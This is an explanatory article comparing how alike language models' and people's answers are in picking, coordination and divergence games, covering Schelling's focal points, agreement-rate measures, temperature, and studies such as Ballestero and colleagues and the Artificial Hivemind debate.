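# How Alike Language Models Choose, Compared with People, in Coordination Games

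## Coordination games, focal points and how a model picks an answer

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, write text in reply to a request, and many requests have more than one acceptable answer. Someone who asks for the name of a city, a title for a talk or a time for a meeting will often accept any of several replies, but the model still has to give one. When thousands of copies of one model, or models from several companies, receive the same request, their answers may match or differ. The person asking sometimes wants them to match, as when two assistants must propose the same meeting place. Different answers are better in other cases, such as when many job applicants would like employers to make different mistakes. Economists study these two situations with a pair of simple games.

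### Two games and their payoffs

In a coordination game, players who cannot communicate earn a reward for choosing the same option. In a divergence game, they earn it for choosing different options. In the payoffs below, for two players and three options, one player chooses the row, the other chooses the column, and each receives the number in the cell.

Coordination game:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
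| **A** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Divergence game:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **B** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **C** | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The payoffs in the coordination game give a player no reason to prefer one option over another. A is the best reply if the other player chooses A, but the same holds for B and C, and swapping the names of the options leaves the payoff table unchanged. The game therefore has several Nash equilibria, which are pairs of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. With *n* options, the coordination game has *n* equilibria and the divergence game has *n*(*n* − 1), and all of them give the same payoffs.

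Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) show in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* that players who ignore the names of the options and have no way to tell themselves apart can only choose at random, with equal chances for every option. With *n* options, two such players match with probability 1/*n*, which wins them the coordination game, and otherwise they win the divergence game. If the task is to name a letter of the alphabet, they win about 4% of the time when the aim is to match and 96% when the aim is to differ, so the divergence game is in theory much easier.

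Real players take the options' names into account, such as Paris and Tokyo, or heads and tails. These labels are the only thing in a coordination game that can let players do better than chance.

### Focal points

The classic account of how labels do this is by the American economist Thomas Schelling. Schelling (1980), a later edition of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, starts from a couple who lose each other in a department store. The husband should go where his wife will go, but she is going where she expects him to go, which depends on where he expects her to go, and so on without end, so they can't find each other by prediction alone. They need a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too. Schelling calls this a focal point, an option that players choose because it stands out and each expects the other to see that. Salience is the property of standing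 out among options that the payoffs do not distinguish.

Schelling tried a set of coordination puzzles on about forty people. When asked to name heads or tails, with a prize for naming the same side as a partner, 36 said heads and 6 said tails. Two people drawn at random from that group would have matched about three times in four, compared with one time in two if each had flipped a coin. When asked where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York City with no prior agreement, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. Schelling called the sample unscientific and noted that respondents may have chosen the station because they lived in New Haven, Connecticut. Such an influence fits his theory, in which what stands out depends on who the players are and what they know about each other.

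A good focal point tends to be unique as well as prominent, because an option that stands out but has several rivals of the same kind leaves the players guessing. One of Schelling's maps had a single house and many crossroads. The eleven people who headed for the house all met, while the four who headed for a crossroads picked four different ones. Finding a good focal point takes some imagination, and Schelling thought poets might do better than logicians at this game.

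Labels on the options help much less when the aim is to differ. Both players may see that heads stands out, but they still do not know which of them should take tails. They need some difference between themselves or a good way to randomise. In Schelling's example, a telephone call drops, and if both people ring back, both get a busy signal. A convention that whoever placed the call rings again would solve the problem, but it relies on a difference between the players, which two identical players with identical instructions do not have.

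### What people pick and what they match on

Schelling suspected that people say heads partly because they are thinking about their partner, and not only because heads comes to mind first. He wrote that people asked just to pick a positive number give answers like 3, 7, 13, 100 and 1, whereas people trying to match each other mostly say 1. The smallest number gives them a unique answer to converge on when there is no single favourite.

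Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested the idea by giving the same questions to two groups. One group did a picking task, which is a request for any valid answer with no reward for matching or differing. The experimenters told the other group that they had paired each person at random with someone else in the room, whose identity would stay secret, and that the objective was to give the same answer as that person. Geurts (2015), in *Common salience*, a set of lecture slides, reproduces the instructions and the leading answers to four of the questions:

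| Request | Leading answers when picking | Leading answers when matching |
|---|---|---|
| Any flower | rose 35.2%, daffodil 13.6% | rose 66.7%, daisy 13.3% |
| Any colour | blue 38.6%, red 33.0% | red 58.9%, blue 27.8% |
| Any year | 1971 8.0%, 1990 6.8%, 2000 6.8% | 1990 61.1%, 2000 11.1% |
| Any positive number | 7 11.4%, 2 10.2% | 1 40.0%, 7 14.4% |

In every row, the answers are more concentrated when people try to match. The rose's larger share is easy to explain because it was already the favourite flower. In the other three rows, the most common answer changes. The number 1 went from 4.5% of answers to 40%, and the year 1990 from 6.8% to 61.1%. Years that people pick freely may well be personal ones, such as a year of birth, which a stranger couldn't guess.

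Mehta and colleagues distinguished three kinds of salience that could produce such answers. An option has primary salience if it comes to the player's own mind, as when someone thinks of a rose and writes it down. It has secondary salience if the player expects it to come to the other player's mind, as when someone who prefers orchids writes "rose" because most people would. It has Schelling salience if it stands out by a rule both players can find, as 1 does for being the smallest positive whole number, whether or not anyone would have thought of it unprompted.

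The number question favours the third kind, because a player who correctly guessed what comes to other people's minds would have said 7. But players can be wrong about what others think of first. If most of them believed that 1 was the popular pick, secondary salience would explain the result just as well. Bardsley and colleagues dealt with this in a later experiment on people in Amsterdam and Nottingham by adding a third instruction. Some participants picked, some tried to match, and some guessed what another participant would choose. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave the same three instructions to more than 20 language models.

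### Baseline and strategic similarity

Two players can match because they reasoned about each other or just because they have the same habits. Players who all think of roses will win the coordination game even if they don't notice that they are in one. The same habit will make them lose the divergence game unless they notice that they need to give different answers.

Ballestero and colleagues built their study of language models around this distinction. They start from "algorithmic monoculture", a term that compares reliance on similar algorithms to a farm that grows a single crop. Primary algorithmic monoculture, or more plainly baseline similarity, is how similar answers are when nothing rewards matching or differing. A picking task measures it, and it corresponds to primary salience in people. Strategic algorithmic monoculture, or strategic similarity, is the change from that baseline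 when players adjust to a reward, upward if matching is rewarded and downward if differing is. It covers both secondary and Schelling salience.

The experiment follows Mehta and colleagues, with a divergence game added. It uses twelve open-ended requests, including requests for a city, a colour, a disease, a month and a character trait. In the picking version, the model reads only a request to name any city in the world. In the coordination version, it also reads that another language model is choosing a city at the same time, and that it will receive a reward only if both select the same name. The divergence version replaces "same" with "different". Human participants saw equivalent instructions and could earn a one-dollar bonus. The models earned nothing, so for them, pursuing the "reward" only meant following the prompt.

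Both game prompts tell the model to think thoroughly before it answers, but the picking prompt does not. For the models, then, the three versions differ in more than incentives, which Ballestero and colleagues describe as the only difference. Some of the change between picking and playing could therefore come from extra deliberation, whatever its subject. Comparing the two games with each other avoids this problem, since their prompts are identical apart from the incentives.

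### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, it uses the request and its reply so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula converts these scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the reply and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. For example, the probability of "New York" is the probability of "New" times the probability of "York" after "New".

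Temperature is a setting that makes the draw more or less random. The software divides every score by the temperature *T* before converting it to a probability, so a token with score *s* gets a probability proportional to e^(*s*/*T*). In an invented example, a model at temperature 1 outputs Tokyo with probability 60%, Paris with 30% and Lima with 10%. At temperature 0.5, the same scores give Tokyo 78%, Paris 20% and Lima 2%. At temperature 2, they give 47%, 33% and 19%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of Tokyo approaches 100%. The chance that two separate runs produce the same city is 65% at temperature 0.5, 46% at 1 and 37% at 2.

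Developers recommend different temperature settings, which matters for any comparison between models. Of the 16 models that Ballestero and colleagues tested, eight ran at temperature 1 and eight at 0.5. Other things being equal, the models at 0.5 will repeat the same answers more often.

Ballestero and colleagues define an algorithmic player as a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible answers to each prompt, and a model in a game fits this definition. Two copies of a model given the same prompt have the same probabilities, but each draws its answer separately, so they agree more often when the probability is concentrated on a few answers. A model's default is the answer it gives most often when many answers would be acceptable. If a model always gives its default, two copies of it will score perfectly in the coordination game and zero in the divergence game.

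The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text by many different writers. The resulting base model continues text and has no particular disposition to answer questions. Given "Please name a city", it may carry on with "Please name a river", as a printed quiz would. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer trains it on examples of good replies, then on judgements about which of two replies is better, and also uses reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring replies more probable. These methods usually score each reply on its own, so a model that answers "Tokyo" to everyone is not penalised for repeating itself, because each reply is a good answer. Nearly all the models that people talk to have been through both stages, so a picking task normally measures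 their combined effect.

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and the answer then depends on that working as well as on the request. This can make agreement more or less likely. Each token of the working is drawn at random, so two runs may reason differently and name different cities. But the working can also include reasoning about what another player would choose, which secondary and Schelling salience require. Aharon and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of two open models from OpenAI and found that more effort did not clearly improve matching. The larger model, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote an elaborate rationale and then chose the first option on the list, even though the experimenters had shuffled the list.

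A model's answers in either game start from the probabilities it already has. Models that share the same defaults are therefore likely to do well when the goal is to match and badly when the goal is to differ, even before any of them considers a partner. People have shared habits too. When Mehta and colleagues asked people to name any colour, more than seven in ten said blue or red. It therefore makes sense to begin with the picking task, which shows how alike models' choices are, compared with people's, before anyone has a reason to match.

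## How to measure whether players choose alike

In the picking task of Ballestero and colleagues, 105 people each named a flower, and 51 wrote "rose". To compare their agreement with a language model's, researchers need to summarize the answers as one number, usually the agreement rate. This is the probability that two independently drawn players give the same answer. Studies of people often call it the coordination index, but that name fits badly when players are rewarded for giving different answers.

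### From shares to an agreement rate

Suppose a share *p* of the players gives a certain answer. Two players drawn at random both give it with probability *p* × *p*. They can match on any answer, so the agreement rate is the sum of these products:

agreement rate = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + …

For the flower question, the five most common answers make up almost all of the sum. The models' columns below pool 50 answers from each of the 16 models.

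| People's answer | Share | Share squared | Models' answer | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 48.6% | 0.2362 | rose | 70.9% | 0.5027 |
| daisy | 20.0% | 0.0400 | sunflower | 12.6% | 0.0159 |
| lily | 6.7% | 0.0045 | daisy | 5.2% | 0.0027 |
| iris | 4.8% | 0.0023 | tulip | 4.4% | 0.0019 |
| tulip | 3.8% | 0.0014 | lily | 2.6% | 0.0007 |
| **Sum** | | **0.284** | **Sum** | | **0.524** |

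Two people therefore name the same flower slightly more than a quarter of the time, and two answers drawn from the models' pool match about half the time.

Squaring gives most of the weight to the most common answer and very little to rare ones. The rose alone makes up 83% of the human sum and 96% of the models' sum. Ballestero and colleagues therefore also counted how many different answers each group gave. This count grows with group size, so they took random subsamples of 50 people to match the 50 runs of each model.

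The agreement rate needs a small correction for group size too. The squares include the chance of drawing the same player twice, and a player always matches themselves. To exclude this, the second player has to come from the other *N* − 1. If *m* of the *N* players gave a certain answer, that answer contributes

(*m* / *N*) × ((*m* − 1) / (*N* − 1))

For the rose, this is 51/105 × 50/104, or 0.234. The correction lowers the human total for the five flowers from 0.284 to 0.279. The 17 people who named some other flower can add at most 0.004, since none of those flowers got more than four votes. The correction hardly matters with a hundred players, but without it, three people who name three different flowers would score 0.33 even though they never match.

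The same idea works for two different groups or models. The chance that they match on a given answer is its share in one times its share in the other, and the same player can't be drawn twice. The agreement rate between two runs of one model is its self-agreement, and the rate between runs of two different models is their cross-model agreement. For example, if one model always says "rose" and another always says "sunflower", each has a self-agreement of 1, but their cross-model agreement is 0.

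Apart from sampling error, cross-model agreement cannot exceed the average of the two models' self-agreements. If the two models give an answer in shares *p* and *q* of their responses, then *pq* is at most (*p*² + *q*²)/2, because (*p* − *q*)² cannot be negative. Summing over all answers gives the result, with equality only if the two models have identical shares. A study that reports only self-agreement therefore reports the highest agreement figure possible for its models.

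The 0.52 for flowers is close to what we would get by comparing only answers from different models, because about 94% of all possible pairs among the 800 pooled answers join two different models.

### Open questions and lists of options

Ballestero and colleagues used open questions, such as asking the player to name any flower. Aharon and colleagues instead gave players a list of options to choose from. A list makes it easy to tell which answers match, but it also lets players choose based on the order of the options.

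Language models tend to favour certain positions in a list, often the first. This habit looks like agreement about the options themselves when every run uses the same order, and like disagreement when the order changes between runs, because the favoured position then holds different options. Aharon and colleagues dealt with this by putting each question to a model 30 times in each of three random orders, 90 runs in all. That helps, but three orders are too few to remove the effect. If each order starts with a different option, a model that always picks the first one will split its 90 answers evenly among three options, for a pooled agreement rate of 0.33. With five options, chance would give 0.20, so the model would still seem to have some preference among them. Shuffling the options afresh for every run would bring its rate down to chance.

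Fixed lists allow a direct comparison with chance. Aharon and colleagues multiply the agreement rate by the number of options and call the result the normalised coordination index. Players who choose every option with equal probability score 1 on a list of any length. The agreement rate of about 0.75 in Schelling's heads-or-tails puzzle gives an index of about 1.5. The same rate on a question with twelve options would give about 9.

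The index is awkward to average over questions with different numbers of options, because perfect agreement scores 2 on heads or tails but 12 on the months of the year, so questions with many options can dominate the average. The index also requires a known number of options, and nobody can say how many flowers or character traits a player is choosing from. For such open questions, it is better to use the plain agreement rate and compare it with people's rate instead of with chance.

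### Independent runs, and enough of them

The agreement rate assumes that players choose independently. If a model names fifty cities in one conversation, its earlier answers stay in its context, and it will probably avoid repeating them. Ballestero and colleagues therefore sent every request as a separate call with no shared memory. This setup also resembles many copies of a model serving different users without access to each other's work.

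How many calls are enough depends on the precision that the comparison needs. With *N* players, the standard error of the agreement rate (the typical size of its sampling error) is roughly

2 × √((Σ*p*³ − (Σ*p*²)²) / *N*)

where Σ means the sum over all answers. For the 105 people and their flowers, this is about 0.04, so the true human figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.36. That is a wide range, though still well short of 0.52. For a single model that says "rose" 70% of the time and "sunflower" 30%, the true self-agreement is 0.58, and 50 runs would estimate it with a standard error of about 0.05. One question is thus a weak basis for ranking two similar models. Averaging over twelve questions helps considerably.

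Researchers can also do a simple check of whether they have enough runs, by recomputing a result with more and more runs while holding the prompts and the temperature fixed. *CogGym* (2026), a project that compares human and machine cognition, includes such a check for Google's model Gemma 4. But this check doesn't show whether a study covers enough models. Another thousand runs of the same 16 models would describe those 16 more precisely, though they would help little in predicting how a seventeenth would answer.

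### People who answer with a chatbot

People who take paid surveys online can paste the question into a chatbot, so a "human" sample may include model answers. This will usually push the human agreement rate towards the models' rate and hide part of the difference.

Ballestero and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and took precautions against answers from bots and chatbots. The survey had a test to screen out bots, disabled copying, pasting and right-clicking, and displayed an alert when a participant switched to another browser tab. It also contained hidden instructions that a chatbot might follow but a person would not see. Most participants never switched tabs, and many switched once, plausibly to copy their Prolific ID. Participants could still have typed the questions into a chatbot on their phones, but they had little reason to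 do so when asked only to name a flower.

### Deciding which answers are the same

The answers "Rose", "roses" and "Rosé" should presumably count as one flower. Ballestero and colleagues removed accents and capitals, corrected spelling by hand, and then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to merge plurals with singulars, adjectives with nouns, and alternative names for the same thing. Researchers have to decide how far to merge answers, and that decision can affect the agreement rate more than sampling error does. In the picking task for colours, "blue" made up 77.5% of the pooled models' answers, "cerulean" 7.4% and "sky blue" 1.6%. The agreement rate is about 0.61 if these count as three colours, and about 0.75 if cerulean and sky blue count as blue.

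Answers were also merged separately for people and for models, so one disease appears as "covid" in the human answers and "covid-19" in the models' answers. This doesn't affect comparisons within each group, but measuring the agreement rate between a person and a model would require merging the two sets of labels first.

About 4% of the models' replies in the study did not follow the requested format. The researchers used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to recover the answers from roughly half of these and left out the rest. They left out no replies from several models, but 9% of those from Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning. If a model is more likely to break the format when it gives an unusual answer, leaving those replies out will make its choices look more uniform than they are.

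Matching labels only works for short answers. Two essays are almost never identical, even when they make the same point in the same order. For longer texts, researchers usually turn to embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow, and it gives texts with similar meanings arrows that point in similar directions. The similarity of two texts is then the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

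cosine similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

Here **a** · **b** means multiplying the numbers in the same position in the two lists and adding the results, and |**a**| and |**b**| are the lengths of the arrows. Two arrows that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

Cosine similarity measures how alike two texts are, so an average of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of pairs give the same answer. That average could come from texts that are all fairly alike or from a mixture of near-copies and quite different texts. Calling it high requires a reference point.

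### One model run many times is not a crowd

Under any measure, the comparison also depends on who the players are. Ballestero and colleagues asked each person once and each model 50 times. Fifty runs of one model are more like one person answering the same question fifty times, with no memory of the earlier answers, than like a survey of fifty people. Nobody can do that experiment on a person, so we don't know how often people would agree with themselves. They may well do so often, since someone whose favourite flower is the orchid would presumably keep saying "orchid".

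Several studies have compared the spread of a model's repeated answers with the spread among people. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, Brousse and Radpour (2026) had 108 people read sentences containing "even" or "only" and rate the ability of the person described from 1 to 5. They ran Meta's Llama 3.3 on the same sentences 20 times each at temperature 1. For the sentences with "only", people's ratings averaged 4.31, while the model gave a 5 in all 2,400 runs. In a follow-up on some of the sentences, its ratings stayed highly stable at temperatures from 0 to 2. They conclude that variation between repeated runs is noise around a single judgement, whereas different people have different judgements.

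Repeated runs of a model vary less than people do, but how much less depends on the model and the question. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) tested GPT-5-mini as a stand-in for survey respondents by giving it a persona, which is a short description of a person. The variance between repeated runs was on average 12% of the variance between real people who fit the same persona, ranging from 4.5% for a question on life satisfaction to 31.5% for one on loyalty to leaders. In *CogGym*, repeated runs at temperature 1 recovered 72% of human variability for GPT-5.2, 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% for Gemma 4 and 10% for Claude Opus. Because the range is so wide, no standard adjustment can convert a model's agreement with itself into the level of agreement a crowd would show.

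Cross-model agreement is the fairer number to compare with human agreement, because two different models are the closer counterpart to two different people. The comparison is still imperfect. Three of the models that Ballestero and colleagues tested are DeepSeek versions of Llama or Qwen, and the set also included other Llama and Qwen models. Including such closely related models will tend to raise average agreement. The people were all in the United States and fluent in English, a deliberate choice because shared culture may help people coordinate. People from many countries would probably have agreed less.

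Self-agreement is still the right measure for some purposes. If a thousand people who used to write their own answers now ask the same assistant, the change in variety depends on how often the assistant repeats an answer, compared with how often those people used to agree. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) defends comparing one model with many people on these grounds. But this comparison measures the effect of replacing a crowd with one model, so it can't establish that models in general are more alike than people are.

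### The "Artificial Hivemind" and its missing baseline

A dispute over one widely discussed result shows how much the reference point matters. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, including one for a metaphor about time. In the main analysis, 25 models answered each request 50 times, and an OpenAI embedding model measured how similar the answers were. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. For pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some answers were identical word for word, such as a motto for a self-help page that two Qwen models produced.

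As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues drew random pairs from the whole pool of answers, and these scored between 0.1 and 0.2, far below 0.8. But a random pair usually consists of answers to two different requests, such as a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Answers to the same request will score above this baseline even if they come from people with nothing in common.

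In September 2026, critics reanalysed the original answers from 43 of the models with a stricter comparison. They looked for pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. To sort the answers by idea, they used embedding clusters for 50 requests and a language model that read the texts for 15 requests. The median similarity of different-idea pairs was 0.72 with the clusters and 0.70 with the language model. Most of the difference between 0.1 and 0.8 therefore comes from answering the same request, which leads to similar topics, vocabulary and format.

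Some of the effect remains. The first row below gives Jiang and colleagues' figures for a sampling method meant to increase variety, and the other two give the critics' figures for different-idea pairs.

| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, variety-oriented sampling | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, sorted by a language model | 54% | 20% |
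| Different ideas, sorted by clustering | 61% | 32% |

Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. This suggests that the models do repeat ideas, but less than the original baseline implies. Even the stricter comparison doesn't show whether they repeat ideas more than people do. People repeat ideas too, so a human sample would contain many same-idea pairs. And the different-idea pairs all came from models, so any writing style the models share may have raised the 0.70 to 0.72.

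The metaphors about time show the problem without any embeddings. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters of answers, with time as a river and time as a weaver. When the critics had a language model label all 2,150 answers from the 43 models, 90% compared time to a river, 4.5% to a thief and about 3% to weaving. Two answers drawn at random would both use the river about 81% of the time. But the river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, going back at least to Heraclitus. If 90% of people would also choose the river, the models are no more alike than people are.

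Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements of the models' answers, but no answers written by people. The critics tried to collect some in a small pilot on three requests, but discarded it because they suspected that chatbots had written most of the submissions.

Another of the original measurements lacked a reference point. For each request, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers in the pool and counted how many of the 25 models had written them. The average was about 8. The count could be as low as 1 if every model wrote in its own distinct way, and would be about 22 if the models were indistinguishable. The average is closer to what distinct models would produce, but nobody knows what 25 different people would score.

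Davey and colleagues supplied a human baseline in October 2026, though for different requests. They used 390 prompts in 13 languages from a dataset in which volunteers had written answers, usually about three per prompt, and had 23 open models answer each prompt 50 times. With the same embedding model as Jiang and colleagues, the average similarities were:

| Pair of answers | Average similarity |
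|---|---|
| Same model, two runs | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

More than half of the apparent gap between models and people comes from comparing a model with itself rather than with other models. Similarity within one model exceeds the human figure by 0.200, but similarity between different models exceeds it by only 0.093. This smaller gap appears in 12 of the 13 languages (all but Basque), and 245 of the 253 pairs of models were more alike than the people were. Each of the other eight pairs included one of two very small models that often wrote gibberish in languages other than English, which an embedding model scores as variety.

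Length could still affect the comparison, because the models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones. Davey and colleagues checked this for repeated runs of one model by cutting every answer to 500 characters and measuring the overlap in short strings of letters. The gap on that measure barely changed, from 0.141 to 0.138. The gap also appeared with two other embedding models. Davey and colleagues did not run these checks on pairs of different models, so the 0.093 figure relies on one embedding model and answers of unequal length. Asking for a single word avoids both problems, because the answers are then the same length and can be compared without an embedding.

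## Comparing models with people when nothing rewards agreement

Ballestero and colleagues asked both people and models twelve questions that call for such short answers. They recruited 301 people in the United States on 24 November 2025 and randomly assigned each to one of the three versions: 105 picked an answer, 99 tried to match a partner and 97 tried to differ from one. Each person answered all twelve questions in random order, typically in about four minutes. In the same month, 16 models answered every question 50 times in every version, giving 28,800 answers.

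Three days before recruiting anyone, the researchers preregistered the study by filing their hypotheses and planned analyses with an online registry. They mainly predicted that models would do better than people in the matching game and worse in the differing game. They also committed to comparing agreement rates in the picking task but did not predict which group would agree more. They planned to test 15 models but accidentally collected data from a sixteenth, which they kept. They report that leaving out any one model changes none of the findings.

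### Agreement by model

When nothing rewarded matching, two people gave the same answer 14% of the time, compared with 58% for two runs of the same model. All 16 models matched more often than people did, and each difference was statistically significant. The last column below shows whether a model wrote out any reasoning before it answered.

| Player | Agreement rate | Different answers per question | Visible reasoning |
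|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 0.92 | 1.4 | hardly any |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 0.89 | 1.6 | no |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Anthropic) | 0.71 | 3.6 | no |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 0.69 | 2.8 | hardly any |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 0.68 | 3.5 | no |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 0.66 | 3.3 | no |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.65 | 3.0 | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 0.61 | 4.5 | yes |
| Phi-4-Reasoning (Microsoft) | 0.59 | 3.4 | yes |
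| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 0.57 | 3.9 | hardly any |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.54 | 4.6 | hardly any |
| Qwen3-14B (Alibaba) | 0.45 | 5.3 | yes |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 0.37 | 6.8 | yes |
| DeepSeek's Llama 70B | 0.37 | 7.0 | yes |
| DeepSeek's Qwen 14B | 0.35 | 9.4 | yes |
| DeepSeek's Llama 8B | 0.27 | 12.4 | yes |
| **People** | **0.14** | **31.8** | |

Fifty people gave an average of about 32 different answers per question, while 50 runs of Gemma 3 gave an average of 1.4. Gemma must therefore have given the same answer all 50 times on at least seven of the twelve questions.

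Low temperature settings do not explain the result, since the eight models run at temperature 0.5 averaged 0.50 and the eight run at temperature 1 averaged 0.66.

Agreement between different models averaged 37%, which is the fairer figure to compare with agreement between people. About half of the 44-point gap between models and people therefore comes from pairing a model with itself. Different models still agreed with each other more often than people did, by 23 points. Davey and colleagues found a similar split for longer texts.

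### Agreement by question

Agreement varies widely between questions, which the averages don't show. The table below gives each group's most common answer and an approximate agreement rate, based on the five most common answers. Including rarer answers would raise the rate by a few hundredths at most. The model figures pool all 16 models, so they mostly reflect agreement between different models.

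| Question | People's favourite | Models' favourite | Agreement, people | Agreement, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car maker | Ford 28.6% | Toyota 92.1% | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Athlete | Michael Jordan 25.0% | LeBron James 67.6% | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Colour | blue 43.8% | blue 77.5% | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| City | Paris 14.4% | Tokyo 44.7% | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Food | pizza 23.8% | pizza 52.9% | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Flower | rose 48.6% | rose 70.9% | 0.28 | 0.52 |
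| Positive number | 2 20.0% | 7 37.2% | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Character trait | honesty 18.1% | empathy 28.4% | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Month | April 12.4% | January 22.8% | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Disease | cancer 32.7% | diabetes 29.2% | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Shape | triangle 32.7% | triangle 38.5% | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Letter | A 41.9% | A 27.3% | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The gap is largest for cars, but the overall result does not depend on that question. Without it, these approximate rates still average about 0.31 for models and 0.13 for people.

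Models and people have the same favourite answer on only five of the twelve questions. On some of the others, many people also give the models' favourite, with 22.9% naming Toyota and 19.2% naming LeBron James. But the models' favourite city, Tokyo, is not among the five that people named most. Tokyo and Paris together make up 84% of the models' cities, while people's five most popular choices make up only 38% of theirs.

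On the letter question, people agreed more than the pooled models did. About 42% of people wrote A, while the models' most common letters were A, M, Q, G and E. The difference could be sampling error, but the models were clearly not much more alike than people here. People also converge when a question has an obvious answer, such as how to complete the phrase "as busy as a" (*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, 2026).

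A varied pool of answers can also come from models that each repeat themselves but have different defaults. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an example from mathematics, where many proofs would have been valid. Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 consistently used induction, while GPT-5 and GPT-4o preferred to use Euler's theorem.

### Newer models

Developers have released several generations of models since November 2025. The closest thing to a repeat of the picking task on recent models is a much larger survey, *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026). Parikh asked 105 models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 5.5, to name a member of each of 95 categories, such as trees or car brands, and in one further prompt just to "pick a word". Each model answered every prompt eight times, mostly in September and early October 2026.

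Toyota made up 94% of the models' answers for car brands, almost the same share as in the earlier experiment. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, hammer 95% for tools and rose 92% for flowers. When the models could choose any English word, they picked "serendipity" 46% of the time. In the median category, the top answer's share was 58%. Answers from the 87 models from the major labs were slightly more concentrated than those from the full set, so small or unusual models did not cause the concentration.

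Parikh used published norms from around 2004 as the human baseline. US undergraduates had listed as many members of each category as they could, and the first item on each list gives one answer per person for 20 of the categories. The most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. The exceptions were occupation, which was nearly tied, and country, where two thirds of the students named the United States and the models named it twice in 820 answers.

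These figures count each model eight times, so Parikh also gave each model a single vote for its most frequent answer. That comparison covers the 14 categories with complete human data:

| One vote per player, 14 categories | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the top answer | 75% | 34% |
| Effective number of answers | 2.2 | 8.9 |

The effective number is how many equally popular answers would produce the same spread. Models and people had the same favourite in five of the 14 categories. The models mostly choose ordinary answers, since 92% of their votes went to an answer that at least one person had also given. But they rarely give people's second most common answers. When asked for a fruit, 14% of people named orange first, compared with only 3 of 828 model answers.

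Parikh does not treat this as a matched experiment. The students were starting a list rather than giving one answer, they did so about twenty years earlier, and the 20 shared categories have stronger favourites than most of the 96. Nobody appears to have asked the models of late 2026 and a new sample of people the twelve questions used by Ballestero and colleagues, so we don't know how large the gap on those questions is now. But the gap appeared again with other questions, other people and mostly newer models, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one study.

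It is less clear whether models are becoming more alike. Parikh scored each model by the average of −log₂(*p*), where *p* is the share of the other models' answers that match the one it gave. A lower score means more conventional answers, and each extra bit means that the model's answers are half as common among the other models. The score fell from 2.06 for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 2.11 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1.13 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, 1.00, but the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98. No reliable trend remains across the six main developers once small models and flagships are compared separately.

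The survey also gives a reason to be cautious about any one model's rate. Phi-4 matched itself 69% of the time in the earlier experiment, at temperature 0.5. In the survey, at a requested temperature of 1, it was the most unusual of the 105 models and gave about five different answers in eight tries.

### Whether reasoning makes models less alike

Ballestero and colleagues classed 11 of their models as reasoning models and found that these agreed with themselves less when picking, averaging 0.55 compared with 0.66 for the other five.

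The label is a rough guide to what the models did. Gemma 3 and Claude Sonnet 4 both count as reasoning models, but when picking, Claude wrote no reasoning at all and Gemma wrote about one sentence for every two replies. They also have the two highest agreement rates. Grouping the models by whether they wrote substantial reasoning makes the difference larger: the eight that did average 0.46 and the eight that did not average 0.71. (OpenAI's o4-mini is in the second group, though it may have reasoned without showing it.)

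Those groups differ in much more than reasoning, but in two closer comparisons the reasoning model also has the lower rate. Phi-4 has a rate of 0.69 and Phi-4-Reasoning 0.59, both at temperature 0.5. Llama 3.3 70B has a rate of 0.68, while DeepSeek's reasoning version of a 70B Llama model has 0.37, even though it ran at a lower temperature.

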